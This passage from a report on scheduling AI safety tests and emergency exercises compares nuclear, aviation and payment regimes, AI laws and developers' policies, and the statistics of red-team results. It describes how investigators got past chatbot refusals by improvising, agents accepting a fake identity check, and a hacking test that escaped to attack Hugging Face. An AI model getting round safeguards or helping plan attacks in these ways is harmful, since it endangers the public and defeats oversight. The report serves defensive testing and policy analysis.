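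The NRC used to require an exercise of the on-site plan every year. In 1992 the Virginia Electric Power Company petitioned for a two-year interval, with plants maintaining their abilities between exercises. According to the NRC (1996), the change was attractive because it gave plants more flexibility in how they maintained those abilities. The two-year interval is still in force.

For armed attacks, US regulations (eCFR) require quarterly drills and yearly mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises. Federal law (govinfo) requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate security with such exercises at least every three years. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC's interval was eight years until the attacks of September 11, 2001.

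Plants performed better after the interval between exercises shortened. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (2026) that mock attackers had beaten the guards at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, whereas about 5 to 10% of plants now fail each year. This is encouraging but doesn't isolate the effect of the interval, because the NRC also strengthened its security requirements after 2001, for example by requiring plants to prepare for a larger attacking force.

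Politics also influences the intervals. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting security exercises from four a year to at most three at facilities that hold the most sensitive nuclear material, with the stated aim of reducing the burden on licensees while maintaining security. Lowering costs is a legitimate aim, but it is not evidence of how fast guards lose their skills.

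The airport intervals in the table come from US Federal Aviation Administration rules (eCFR) for airports with a Class I certificate, which covers scheduled flights by large airliners. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2022) require a full-scale exercise at least every two years at designated international airports and every four years at other airports. The two countries have similar aircraft and accidents but chose different intervals, which suggests that none of these intervals is exactly right.

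Card payments are the closest of these cases to AI, because the software changes often. Version 4.0.1 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) requires businesses to run both the scan and the penetration test on a regular schedule and repeat them after any significant change. The European Union is closer to the nuclear pattern, requiring a live attack test at least every three years for its most important financial firms.

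An AI company should copy the structure of these schedules rather than the numbers, because a reactor changes little in two years, while the model underlying the supplier's agent may have been replaced several times.

### What frequent exercises cost

Staff time is the most obvious resource that exercises use. The National Academies report that Denver International Airport, which handled 53 million passengers in 2014, had two full-time employees and a manager working on exercises. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) allots 80 to 85 hours for inspectors to evaluate a single two-yearly exercise, excluding the time of plant staff. The supplier's outside red team uses 50 person-days in a fortnight.

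The formula for silent failures helps to weigh such costs against the benefits. Let C be the cost of one test and H the losses the company would expect from a full year with the safeguard broken. Testing then costs C/T a year, while losses from undetected failures average HrT/2 a year. The sum is lowest when

T = √(2C/(rH))

If a shutdown drill costs $500, a year without a working switch would cost $80,000 (H) and r is 0.2, the best interval is three months. If the drill cost a hundred times as much, the best interval would be ten times as long, about two and a half years. This is the main reason full-scale exercises are rare. Nobody knows H precisely, but because the formula takes a square root, an estimate four times too high only halves the interval.

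Frequent exercises also have drawbacks that are harder to put in dollars. People who have sat through a dozen similar exercises may stop taking them seriously, though this is hard to measure. They also learn what to expect from the test, as some of the supplier's managers may have done by November.

The NRC tries to prevent this by requiring scenarios that participants can't anticipate. Over each eight-year cycle, a plant's exercises must include an attack on the site, a rapid escalation and an event with little or no release of radiation. The last requirement is clever because players who know that every exercise ends in disaster will order an evacuation without looking at the evidence.

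Preparing for a known date can also inflate the results. Lyman notes that owners had strengthened their security before the tests that 27 plants failed, so security on an ordinary day may have been worse. A short unannounced drill measures normal readiness better than a large exercise scheduled months ahead.

Grades add to the temptation to rehearse. The NRC is dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" from its force-on-force exercises, and NRC official Jeremy Groom told Nuclear News that this should end a win-or-lose mentality. The change may make plant staff more candid, but it could also make a decline in performance between cycles harder to spot.

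A full exercise should wait until engineers have fixed the important problems from the last one, unless a change to the system makes those findings irrelevant. If the supplier's red team came back every fortnight, the engineers would spend their time answering its questions instead of repairing the filter, and the testers would keep finding the same hole.

### Can automated attacks run all the time?

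Automated attackers avoid some of these drawbacks, and repetition doesn't make them less thorough. If the developer changes the rented model one night, the supplier can know by the next morning that an old attack works again. Continuous testing is clearly better for catching such changes than waiting until January.

Nightly automated testing has the same limit as the weekly shutdown drill. Running a test more often catches detectable failures sooner, but doesn't help with failures the test can't detect. Automated attackers mostly vary known methods, so they could miss a new kind of weakness even after a thousand nightly runs.

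Someone also has to read the results. Suppose the supplier makes 100 automated attempts a night, each with a 1% chance of success. At least one will succeed on 63% of nights even if nothing has changed, and an engineer who gets a phone call each time will soon start ignoring the calls. If the system calls her only after five or more successes, false alarms drop to about one a year, and it would still catch a jump to a 9% success rate on 95% of nights. She should read about the single successes in the morning, because each one may show a way to access a stranger's record.

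Constant testing also creates more opportunities for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Even a very rare escape becomes likely with enough runs, so a test that runs every night needs its sandbox checked and monitored every night.

### A schedule for the energy supplier

The supplier combines cheap, frequent tests with a few expensive ones.

| When | Exercise | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|
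| Every night, and before any change goes live | Saved attacks, run automatically on a copy of the agent | Each run is cheap, and the developer may change the model without notice |
| Every month | The engineer on call rings every emergency number in the incident plan | People change jobs and phones, and the calls take ten minutes |
| Every quarter | An unannounced drill, with ten minutes to cut a copy of the agent off from dummy records | Engineers join and leave the on-call rota during the year |
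| Every May and November | A three-hour tabletop exercise | Managers forget, and six months leaves time to correct the plan |
| Every year, at three in the morning | The engineer cuts off the live agent for one minute | This finds faults that the copy hides, when few customers are writing |
| Every January | Two weeks of attacks by outside testers, with a retest a month later | People find new kinds of weakness, but their time is expensive |
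| Every three years | A full-scale exercise with the developer and outside investigators | Only this tests whether the organisations can work together, and it is hard to arrange |

The three-year interval is the least certain, since the supplier may replace the agent before then. If it does, the full-scale exercise should be held earlier. The developer has already declined to join a tabletop exercise, so the supplier should ask it to take part when the contract comes up for renewal.

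With two tabletop exercises a year, the managers will cover their eight scenario settings in four years, in an order they shouldn't be able to predict.

Postponing one exercise can delay the ones after it. The NRC has a good rule for yearly security training. Plants may complete the training up to three months early or late, but the next due date is still counted from the original one. Likewise, if the supplier's January red team is delayed until March, the next should still take place the following January. A test run after a change should replace a scheduled one only if it is just as thorough.

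The intervals should also change in response to results. The NRC already asks plants to do this when they audit their programmes for deciding who may enter without an escort. Each plant must audit the whole programme about every two years, and decide whether to add audits based on past problems and changes in staff or procedures. Suppose the supplier's quarterly drill finds the switch broken twice in two years. The best estimate of r is then about one failure a year rather than 0.2, and quarterly drills would leave the switch broken about 12% of the time even if they found every fault. Monthly drills would cut this to about 4%, though the engineers should first find out why the switch keeps breaking.

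## What do AI laws and company policies commit developers to?

The EU's AI Act and the state laws of California and New York make frontier developers assess their models and report serious incidents, and the AI Act also requires adversarial testing. None of the three laws sets an interval for red-teaming or requires emergency exercises on a fixed schedule, which regulators do require of nuclear plants and large airports. OpenAI and Anthropic each once promised to practise for emergencies, but the latest versions of their policies don't include those promises.

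### Europe's law and its code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. An annex requires their technical documentation to describe any adversarial testing, and gives red-teaming as an example. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers that neglect them.

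Red-teaming is close to a legal requirement for frontier developers in the EU, but the EU AI Act does not specify who should do it, for how long or how often. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds some of this detail. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code and use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that do not sign have to show this in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined.

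Under that chapter, signatories agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations, for which red-teaming is one optional method, and to test whether people can get around their safeguards. They also agree to keep records of evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five. Their first report on an incident is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. The chapter does not require tabletop exercises, though a company that has never practised reporting an incident could easily miss a two-day deadline.

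OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as a public summary of how the company follows the chapter. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It may skip an update if, for example, a model's capabilities have not materially changed or a more capable model is due within a month. It may also run lighter evaluations when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. Outsiders can tell from these intervals when OpenAI will next review its documents, but not when anyone will next spend two weeks red-teaming a model.

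### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer uses outside assessors and responds to critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report such an incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. The law does not specifically require red-teaming or tabletop exercises.

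Anthropic endorsed the bill and noted that developers would face financial penalties for failing to keep the commitments in their frameworks, so the exact wording of those commitments matters. If a developer writes that it will hold two tabletop exercises a year and holds only one, California could fine it up to $1 million. A developer that writes only that it "maintains an incident response plan" could hold no exercises without breaking its commitment. The law makes published commitments more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to make fewer of them.

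New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after a model was withdrawn. This would have been very useful for red-teaming, because a success rate means little without details of the attacks. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the basis of amendments that replaced most of the text with rules modelled on California's. The amended act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and does not require exercises.

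Neither state law helps the energy supplier much. The supplier does not train frontier models, so the laws don't apply to it, and the risks they address are far larger than a data leak. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines systemic risk partly as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that emails 300 people the wrong payment history falls far below that threshold. If the supplier wants its developer to practise for such a leak, it will have to require this in the contract.

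### Voluntary standards

Among these laws and standards, only NIST's voluntary guidance recommends rehearsing for an emergency. Its AI Risk Management Framework (2023) asks organisations to evaluate the security of their AI systems, assign responsibility for switching off systems that misbehave, and decide how often to review their risk management. A companion profile for generative AI (2024) recommends red-teaming, reviews after incidents and a policy for keeping records of past tests. It also recommends that organisations regularly rehearse their response plans for AI that they obtain from others, but doesn't specify how often.

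ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Following it is voluntary, but companies can hire auditors to certify that they do. A certified company must assess its AI risks, audit itself and hold management reviews at planned intervals, which it chooses, and keep evidence that it has done so. A certificate is some evidence that the company follows up on problems, but it does not show that anyone has attacked the company's systems or practised switching them off.

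| Instrument | Status | Adversarial testing | Emergency exercises | Frequency | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Required | Not required | No interval for testing | Tests and serious incidents |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary to sign | Red-teaming is one accepted method | Not required | Framework assessed yearly | Evaluations for 10 years, incidents for 5 |
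| California's SB 53 | Binding | Not named; developers describe how they assess risk | Not named; developers describe how they respond to incidents | Framework reviewed yearly | Full versions of redacted documents for 5 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| NIST framework and profile | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended for AI from other companies | Left to the organisation | Policy for keeping test history recommended |
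| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Not named; systems need some form of testing | Not named | Planned intervals, chosen by the organisation | Evidence of assessments, audits and reviews |

OpenAI's framework says that the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 "informed" its approach. This does not commit OpenAI to every recommendation in them, so NIST's recommendation that companies rehearse their response plans does not show that OpenAI does.

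### OpenAI's safety drills

In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, would call for safety drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis". Staff would practise their default responses to fast-moving emergencies until they had "muscle memory". OpenAI wanted to know how those responses would hold up under pressure from its business and culture.

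OpenAI's policy only recommended a yearly interval for the drill, left the final say to the company's leaders, and did not require anyone to publish the results. The company made firmer commitments to send its leaders and board a monthly risk report and to run new evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says in its change log that the company will "deprioritize safety drills". It will instead red-team continuously and keep assessing its safeguards, an approach it calls more durable. The policy no longer commits OpenAI to holding drills, though the company may still hold some.

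The new version does contain many commitments on testing. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations before release, and the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper work, such as red-teaming by human experts. OpenAI says a safeguard could be measured by the effort red-teamers need to defeat it and by the time staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. For models above a certain level of capability, OpenAI also requires red-teaming of its corporate, research and product systems, but does not say how often.

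OpenAI's reason for the change is only partly convincing. Continuous red-teaming is clearly better than a yearly drill for testing whether a safeguard still works, but it can't show whether employees will stop an important project when a safeguard fails, or whether they know who may give the order. OpenAI had trouble with this before the attack on Hugging Face, when its on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert. A yearly drill might not have prevented the attack, but it would have addressed this problem more directly than more jailbreak testing.

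OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's SB 53. The framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which sets out how staff judge the severity of an incident, investigate it, correct its causes and decide whether to report it. It lists red-teaming among the ways to check security, and expert red-teaming among the evidence on what a model can do, but it does not mention drills or tabletop exercises. A promise to hold exercises would have had legal force in this document. OpenAI gave up its original promise five months before California enacted the law, so fear of fines cannot explain that decision.

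### Anthropic's readiness exercises

In version 2.2 (May 2025) of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." The policy's change log records no edit to this commitment after version 2.0 (October 2024).

Version 2.2 gives three examples of such scenarios: a model reaching a dangerous level of capability, so that Anthropic has to pause training; a security incident involving a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training); and a severe jailbreak that might force the company to restrict access. These are well chosen, because at least two require somebody to stop work that the company values. But Anthropic did not say how often it would hold the exercises, who would take part or what records it would keep.

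For models that needed Anthropic's "ASL-3" protections, chiefly because they might help people make weapons, the company had to show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It also promised to re-approve these protections at least once a year and to plan periodic security tests by leading outside red-teamers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic's policy page (2026). It no longer includes a promise to run exercises. The change log does not mention the removal, so Anthropic presumably dropped the promise in February 2026 with version 3.0, which the log describes as a comprehensive rewrite.

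Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to make its models safer while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. In version 3.0, Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from the measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it said it could not promise to follow alone. This is a serious argument about pausing development, but it hardly applies to a three-hour tabletop exercise, which would take little of Anthropic's time even if no competitor held one.

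The new policy still contains commitments that do not depend on what competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Those protections include red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks.

Anthropic also set a goal for its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its established reward programmes combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists the goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. The target is unusually demanding because the team has to outperform a crowd of motivated outsiders. But meeting it once doesn't commit Anthropic to testing again the next year, and the company's continuing commitment to red-team is vaguer, with no set interval or amount of effort.

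SB 53 led Anthropic to publish a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such a plan. In its announcement, Anthropic said the framework covers how it responds to safety incidents, but did not mention exercises. It also said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.

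The same announcement praised SB 53 for making sure developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The promise to run exercises was part of the voluntary policy, so it lacked this protection, and Anthropic appears to have dropped it two months later.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is mainly about deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, the process starts with early-warning evaluations, followed by mitigation, an assessment of the remaining risk and a decision on whether to accept it. At certain capability levels, the company also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, but none of these steps is an emergency exercise.

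In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind did aim to evaluate its models with every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. It was sensible to tie testing to changes in the model as well as to time.

xAI's August 2025 risk management framework covers emergencies in more detail. If someone were using xAI's systems to cause a catastrophe, the company would cut off the accounts involved and, if necessary, temporarily shut down the whole system. The energy supplier's managers had a similar plan, but still took 50 minutes to give the order in their first exercise. A shutdown plan is much more reassuring when the company also says how often people practise it.

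Other developers besides these four companies have such policies. An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from the time of Anthropic's version 2.2 counted twelve in total. METR (2025) also released an example framework, based mainly on the EU Code, that any developer may copy. Templates can spread good practice quickly, and adding a line about exercises to a popular one might do more than persuading each developer separately, although a developer can copy language about readiness without doing any preparation.

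### What companies say they do

The best public evidence that frontier developers hold exercises is a news report from October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). Curi reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months.

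An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which is close to the definition of a tabletop exercise. The spokesperson added that OpenAI does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The planning Curi describes is largely political. Companies expect the public and Congress to turn against them after a catastrophe, and they want to influence the laws that follow. Their planners assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly, but that the economy's dependence on AI investment and the spread of open-weight models would make this difficult. Curi says the work includes "red-teaming for worst-case scenarios" but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

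A company's press officers and lobbyists should prepare for the political fallout of a catastrophe, but containing the catastrophe takes different skills. An executive who has rehearsed a call to a senator may still not know who can switch off a model outside working hours. OpenAI's exercises may well cover both, since the spokesperson did not describe the scenarios, but the report does not show that developers are ready for an emergency.

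Governments and the researchers who work with them have published more about their exercises. CISA kept the scenario of its 2024 exercise secret, but RAND Europe published the one it used in Germany, the Netherlands and France, along with an unflattering account of the results.

These accounts cannot show which country is better prepared, because the American exercise was for technical specialists and the European ones were for senior officials. A fair comparison would give similar teams in each country the same scenario and time limits. Still, the European report shows that an organisation can publish the weaknesses found in an exercise without helping attackers.

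### What a missing promise can show

A developer may hold exercises without promising them. OpenAI's current frameworks do not promise exercises, but its spokesperson says that it holds them. Similarly, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on how OpenAI reported serious incidents, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* later described a full response plan. OpenAI may have written the plan in between or had one all along.

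If a developer hasn't publicly promised to hold regular exercises, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't hold them. Suppose that half of all developers hold regular exercises, and that 30% of those that do and 5% of those that don't promise them in public. A developer that makes no promise would still have about a 42% chance of holding them, compared with 50% for developers overall. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible because companies keep many routine practices out of their public policies.

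| What the developer has published | Chance that it holds regular exercises |
|---|---|
| Nobody has checked yet | 50% |
| A promise to hold exercises | 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.025) ≈ 86% |
| No promise | 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475) ≈ 42% |

A developer's promise to hold exercises is fairly strong evidence that it holds them, but finding no promise barely changes the estimate. The absence of a promise would be stronger evidence if nearly every developer that held exercises advertised them.

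Withdrawing a promise is more telling than never having made one, because someone had to decide to remove it. OpenAI's stated reason suggests that it held fewer drills or planned to. Anthropic gave no reason in its change log. It may have stopped its exercises, or it may have kept them and removed the sentence to shorten the policy. In June 2026 it suspended two models for all users, which resembles one of the scenarios in its old policy. This shows that it could restrict access in an emergency, but not that it had practised doing so.

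More importantly, when a policy doesn't promise exercises, outsiders have nothing to check. About once a year, Anthropic has a third party review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could have asked for proof of the exercises under version 2.2, but version 3.4 doesn't promise them, so Anthropic could stop holding them and still receive a perfect report.

Promises with dates are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether the developer is late. Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models, every three to six months. It published one in February 2026 and another, *Risk Report* (2026), in August.

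Deadlines can also make small failures visible. Anthropic's policy history (2026) records that the company admitted in 2024 to finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. Critics might object to Anthropic relaxing a deadline it had missed, but they could see the change. The company's readiness exercises had no due date, so nobody outside could have noticed if one was late.

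A useful public commitment could be short. A developer could promise to hold a tabletop exercise every six months on stopping a model or a test, and to publish the date, the decision practised, and the number of overdue corrective actions. The developer would not need to disclose the scenario or the participants' names. SB 53 would make such a promise enforceable if it were in the developer's compliance framework.

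When its contract comes up for renewal, the energy supplier can ask the developer to rehearse once a year how it would respond to a call from a customer whose agent is leaking records after a model update. The supplier would want to know when the rehearsal took place and how long the developer needed to restore the old version of the model. If the developer refuses, the supplier should plan as though it will have to handle a leak alone.

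## How much can a red-team result prove?

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if every attack fails, the testers have shown only that they found none with the methods and time they had. CSET observes that people often overlook this difference and take "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe.

Company policies tend to call for evidence that attacks fail, as Anthropic's did for its ASL-3 protections. Providing such evidence is much harder than showing that an attack works, because failed attacks can make a claim of safety more believable but can't prove it.

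In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, attacked four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. But Penligent, a security vendor, reports that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 describes universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, which AISI found in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks that AISI had reported, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards, but AISI still expected more red-teaming to find similar methods. FAR.AI's result therefore shows that two of the models were cheap to break, but leaves open whether a better team could have broken the other two.

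### Twelve successes in 400 attempts

In the energy supplier's January exercise, 12 of 400 attempts succeeded, an attack success rate of 3%. If the same testers made another 400 attempts on the same copy of the agent, they would probably get a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this chance variation. If the supplier could repeat the exercise many times and calculate an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

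For a small proportion, Wilson's formula is a good choice. With n attempts, an observed rate p and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the supplier, this gives a range of about 1.7% to 5.2%. One attempt in 60 might succeed, or one in 20, and 400 attempts are too few to tell which.

### No successes in 300 attempts

In the retest a month later, all 300 attempts failed, which still leaves room for a true rate above zero. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

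(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 attempts, it gives an upper bound of about 1%.

A 1% success rate would not stop a thief who can keep trying. In 100 independent attempts, he would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, the same chance as the nightly automated tests.

| Attempts, all of which failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that 100 more attempts at that rate succeed at least once |
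|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The supplier's own bound is weaker than the table suggests, because 120 of its 300 attempts repeated the 12 old attacks, ten times each. The 180 new attempts alone give a bound of 1.7%. Ten failed attempts with an old attack can't rule out that it still works a quarter of the time.

The same caution applies to January's 100 failed attempts to make the agent open a record after an engineer had cut off its access. By the rule of three, the true success rate could be as high as 3%, which is far too high for a safeguard of last resort. But the engineers can get better evidence by checking that the switch cancels the agent's password to the records, so that no message to the agent can restore its access. Attack tests matter most where nobody can inspect the mechanism like this, as with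 a model's decision to refuse a request.

### Why real attackers can do better

These calculations treat attempts as independent, like coin tosses, but the supplier's 12 successes came from only three weaknesses, and seven of them came from one. Suppose a tester got those seven by discovering on the eighth day that the agent accepted a fake identity check, then using the trick six more times. If she had discovered it on the last afternoon and succeeded with it only once, the team would have reported 6 successes in 400, or 1.5%, for the same agent.

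Survey statisticians have a standard correction for observations that come in clusters. If each tester makes m attempts, and the results of any two attempts by the same tester have a correlation of ρ, the number of attempts should be divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The supplier's five testers made 80 attempts each. If results from the same tester had a correlation of even 0.05, the 400 attempts would be equivalent to about 81 independent ones, and the interval would widen to between 0.9% and 9.3%. Nobody knows the true correlation, and five testers are too few to estimate it well, but the simple interval is almost certainly too narrow.

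Criminals' behavior is a bigger problem for the arithmetic than clustering. The 3% is an average over everything the testers tried, including many ideas that never worked. A thief who has read about the fake identity check on a forum will use that and little else, and might succeed nearly every time. The 1% bound likewise applies only to the testers' mix of attacks, so somebody with a better mix could exceed it. Attackers also learn from each refusal and change their approach.

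### The US government's test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, showed how much this kind of adaptation matters when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that investigators needed less than 12 hours with each chatbot to get information that could help someone plan a violent attack. The safeguards reacted every time, for example by refusing or removing information, but the investigators got round them with common techniques.

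*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the investigators' method. They posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI and began with prewritten prompts from government, non-profit and academic sources, which failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, basing each new message on the last answer, and succeeded on all four. If they had stopped after the prewritten prompts, GAO could have reported a success rate of zero.

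GAO also decided beforehand to end a test once a chatbot had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. A limit like this makes a failure informative, because readers know how much effort went into the attempt. The investigators then checked the answers through research, site visits and interviews with experts, though safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. Many red teams skip such checks and count any compliant answer as a success, even if it is wrong.

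The design is much weaker for comparing the chatbots. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO tested each one once, assigned it at random to one of two scenarios and did not disclose which chatbot produced which result. Four successes in four tests prove that the weaknesses existed, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true success rate could be as low as 47%. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the spring, but only repeating the tests could confirm this.

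GAO notes that the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. The best way to measure this contribution is to compare people who have the AI with people who don't. The AI Security Institute did this for laboratory work and found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using frontier models as for a group using only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the models clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

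OpenAI's reply to GAO shows how much a red-team result depends on what one counts. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO judged the outcome of the whole test and counted it as a success. Both could be right, because someone can assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable. The outcome is the better measure of danger, because an attacker who obtains the record has succeeded even if the agent refused many of his earlier messages. This supports the supplier's choice to count whole conversations.

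A red-team result also depends on who the attacker is. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests of ten chatbots in November and December 2025 by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Researchers posing as 13-year-old boys tried 18 scenarios, and eight of the chatbots were willing to help. Claude reliably discouraged them, but a few months later GAO got past Claude's safeguards too. The model may have changed in between, but an investigator with 24 working hours and a set of known tricks is also a very different attacker from a researcher posing as a teenager.

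### Measuring effort in hours

AISI often reports how long its experts need to defeat a safeguard. This avoids having to decide what counts as an attempt, and it gives a rough idea of which attackers the safeguard would stop.

The AI Security Institute's best-known comparison is between two models released six months apart. Jailbreaking the first to get answers about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with a method that was already public. Jailbreaking the second for the same purpose took an expert seven hours and required inventing a new method. The Institute counted a jailbreak only if the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

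Each figure comes from a single search, so luck could have played a part. If successes arrive at random, at a constant rate for a given safeguard, two equally strong safeguards would produce times that differ by a factor of r or more with probability 2/(1 + r). For a factor of 40, this is about 5%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. For a factor of six, it would be 29%, so a committee told that a safeguard now lasts an hour instead of 10 minutes would have only weak evidence of improvement. The second model also required a new method, which is further evidence that its safeguards were stronger.

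However, the time it takes to get past a model's safeguards varies with the type of request, so one figure can't describe the whole model. Davies reports that biological requests took about five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Developers put their strongest safeguards on the areas where they expect the worst harm, and payment histories are unlikely to be among them. The supplier therefore can't infer much about its own risk from its developer's headline result.

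A model's capability is a weak guide to its safety. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The science scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

The time needed to jailbreak a system also applies only to the version tested. The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. The six-hour result therefore doesn't show whether the updates worked.

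### Weaknesses that nobody found

Two teams can estimate how many weaknesses both have missed by comparing their findings, provided they work separately on the same version of the system with the same rules of engagement. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one red team finds 20 weaknesses and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, or half. If it found half of all the weaknesses, its 15 must be half of 30. In general, the estimate is

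total ≈ (first team's findings × second team's findings) / findings in common

which here is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain. With numbers this small, the estimated total could easily be off by six or seven, though it can't be lower than 25.

The method usually underestimates the number of weaknesses because some are easier to find than others. Both teams find the easy ones, so the overlap is large and the search looks nearly complete. For example, an agent might have 20 easy weaknesses, each of which either team has a 70% chance of finding, and 40 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team would find about 18, with about 10 in common. The estimate would be 32, although the agent has 60. The error grows when both teams read the same papers or use the same attack software.

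The estimate can also be too high. If one team attacks by email and the other by chat, their findings will overlap little. The estimate also depends on when two findings count as the same weakness. Organisers should decide this before seeing the results, because splitting one weakness into several can shrink the overlap.

The supplier could try this without hiring anyone by dividing its five testers into two groups that don't talk to each other until the end. It would lose some of the benefit of teamwork, and with only three weaknesses found in January, any estimate would be very rough. But the overlap would still be useful, because if the groups found entirely different weaknesses under the same rules, the supplier should expect many more.

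### Comparing one exercise with the next

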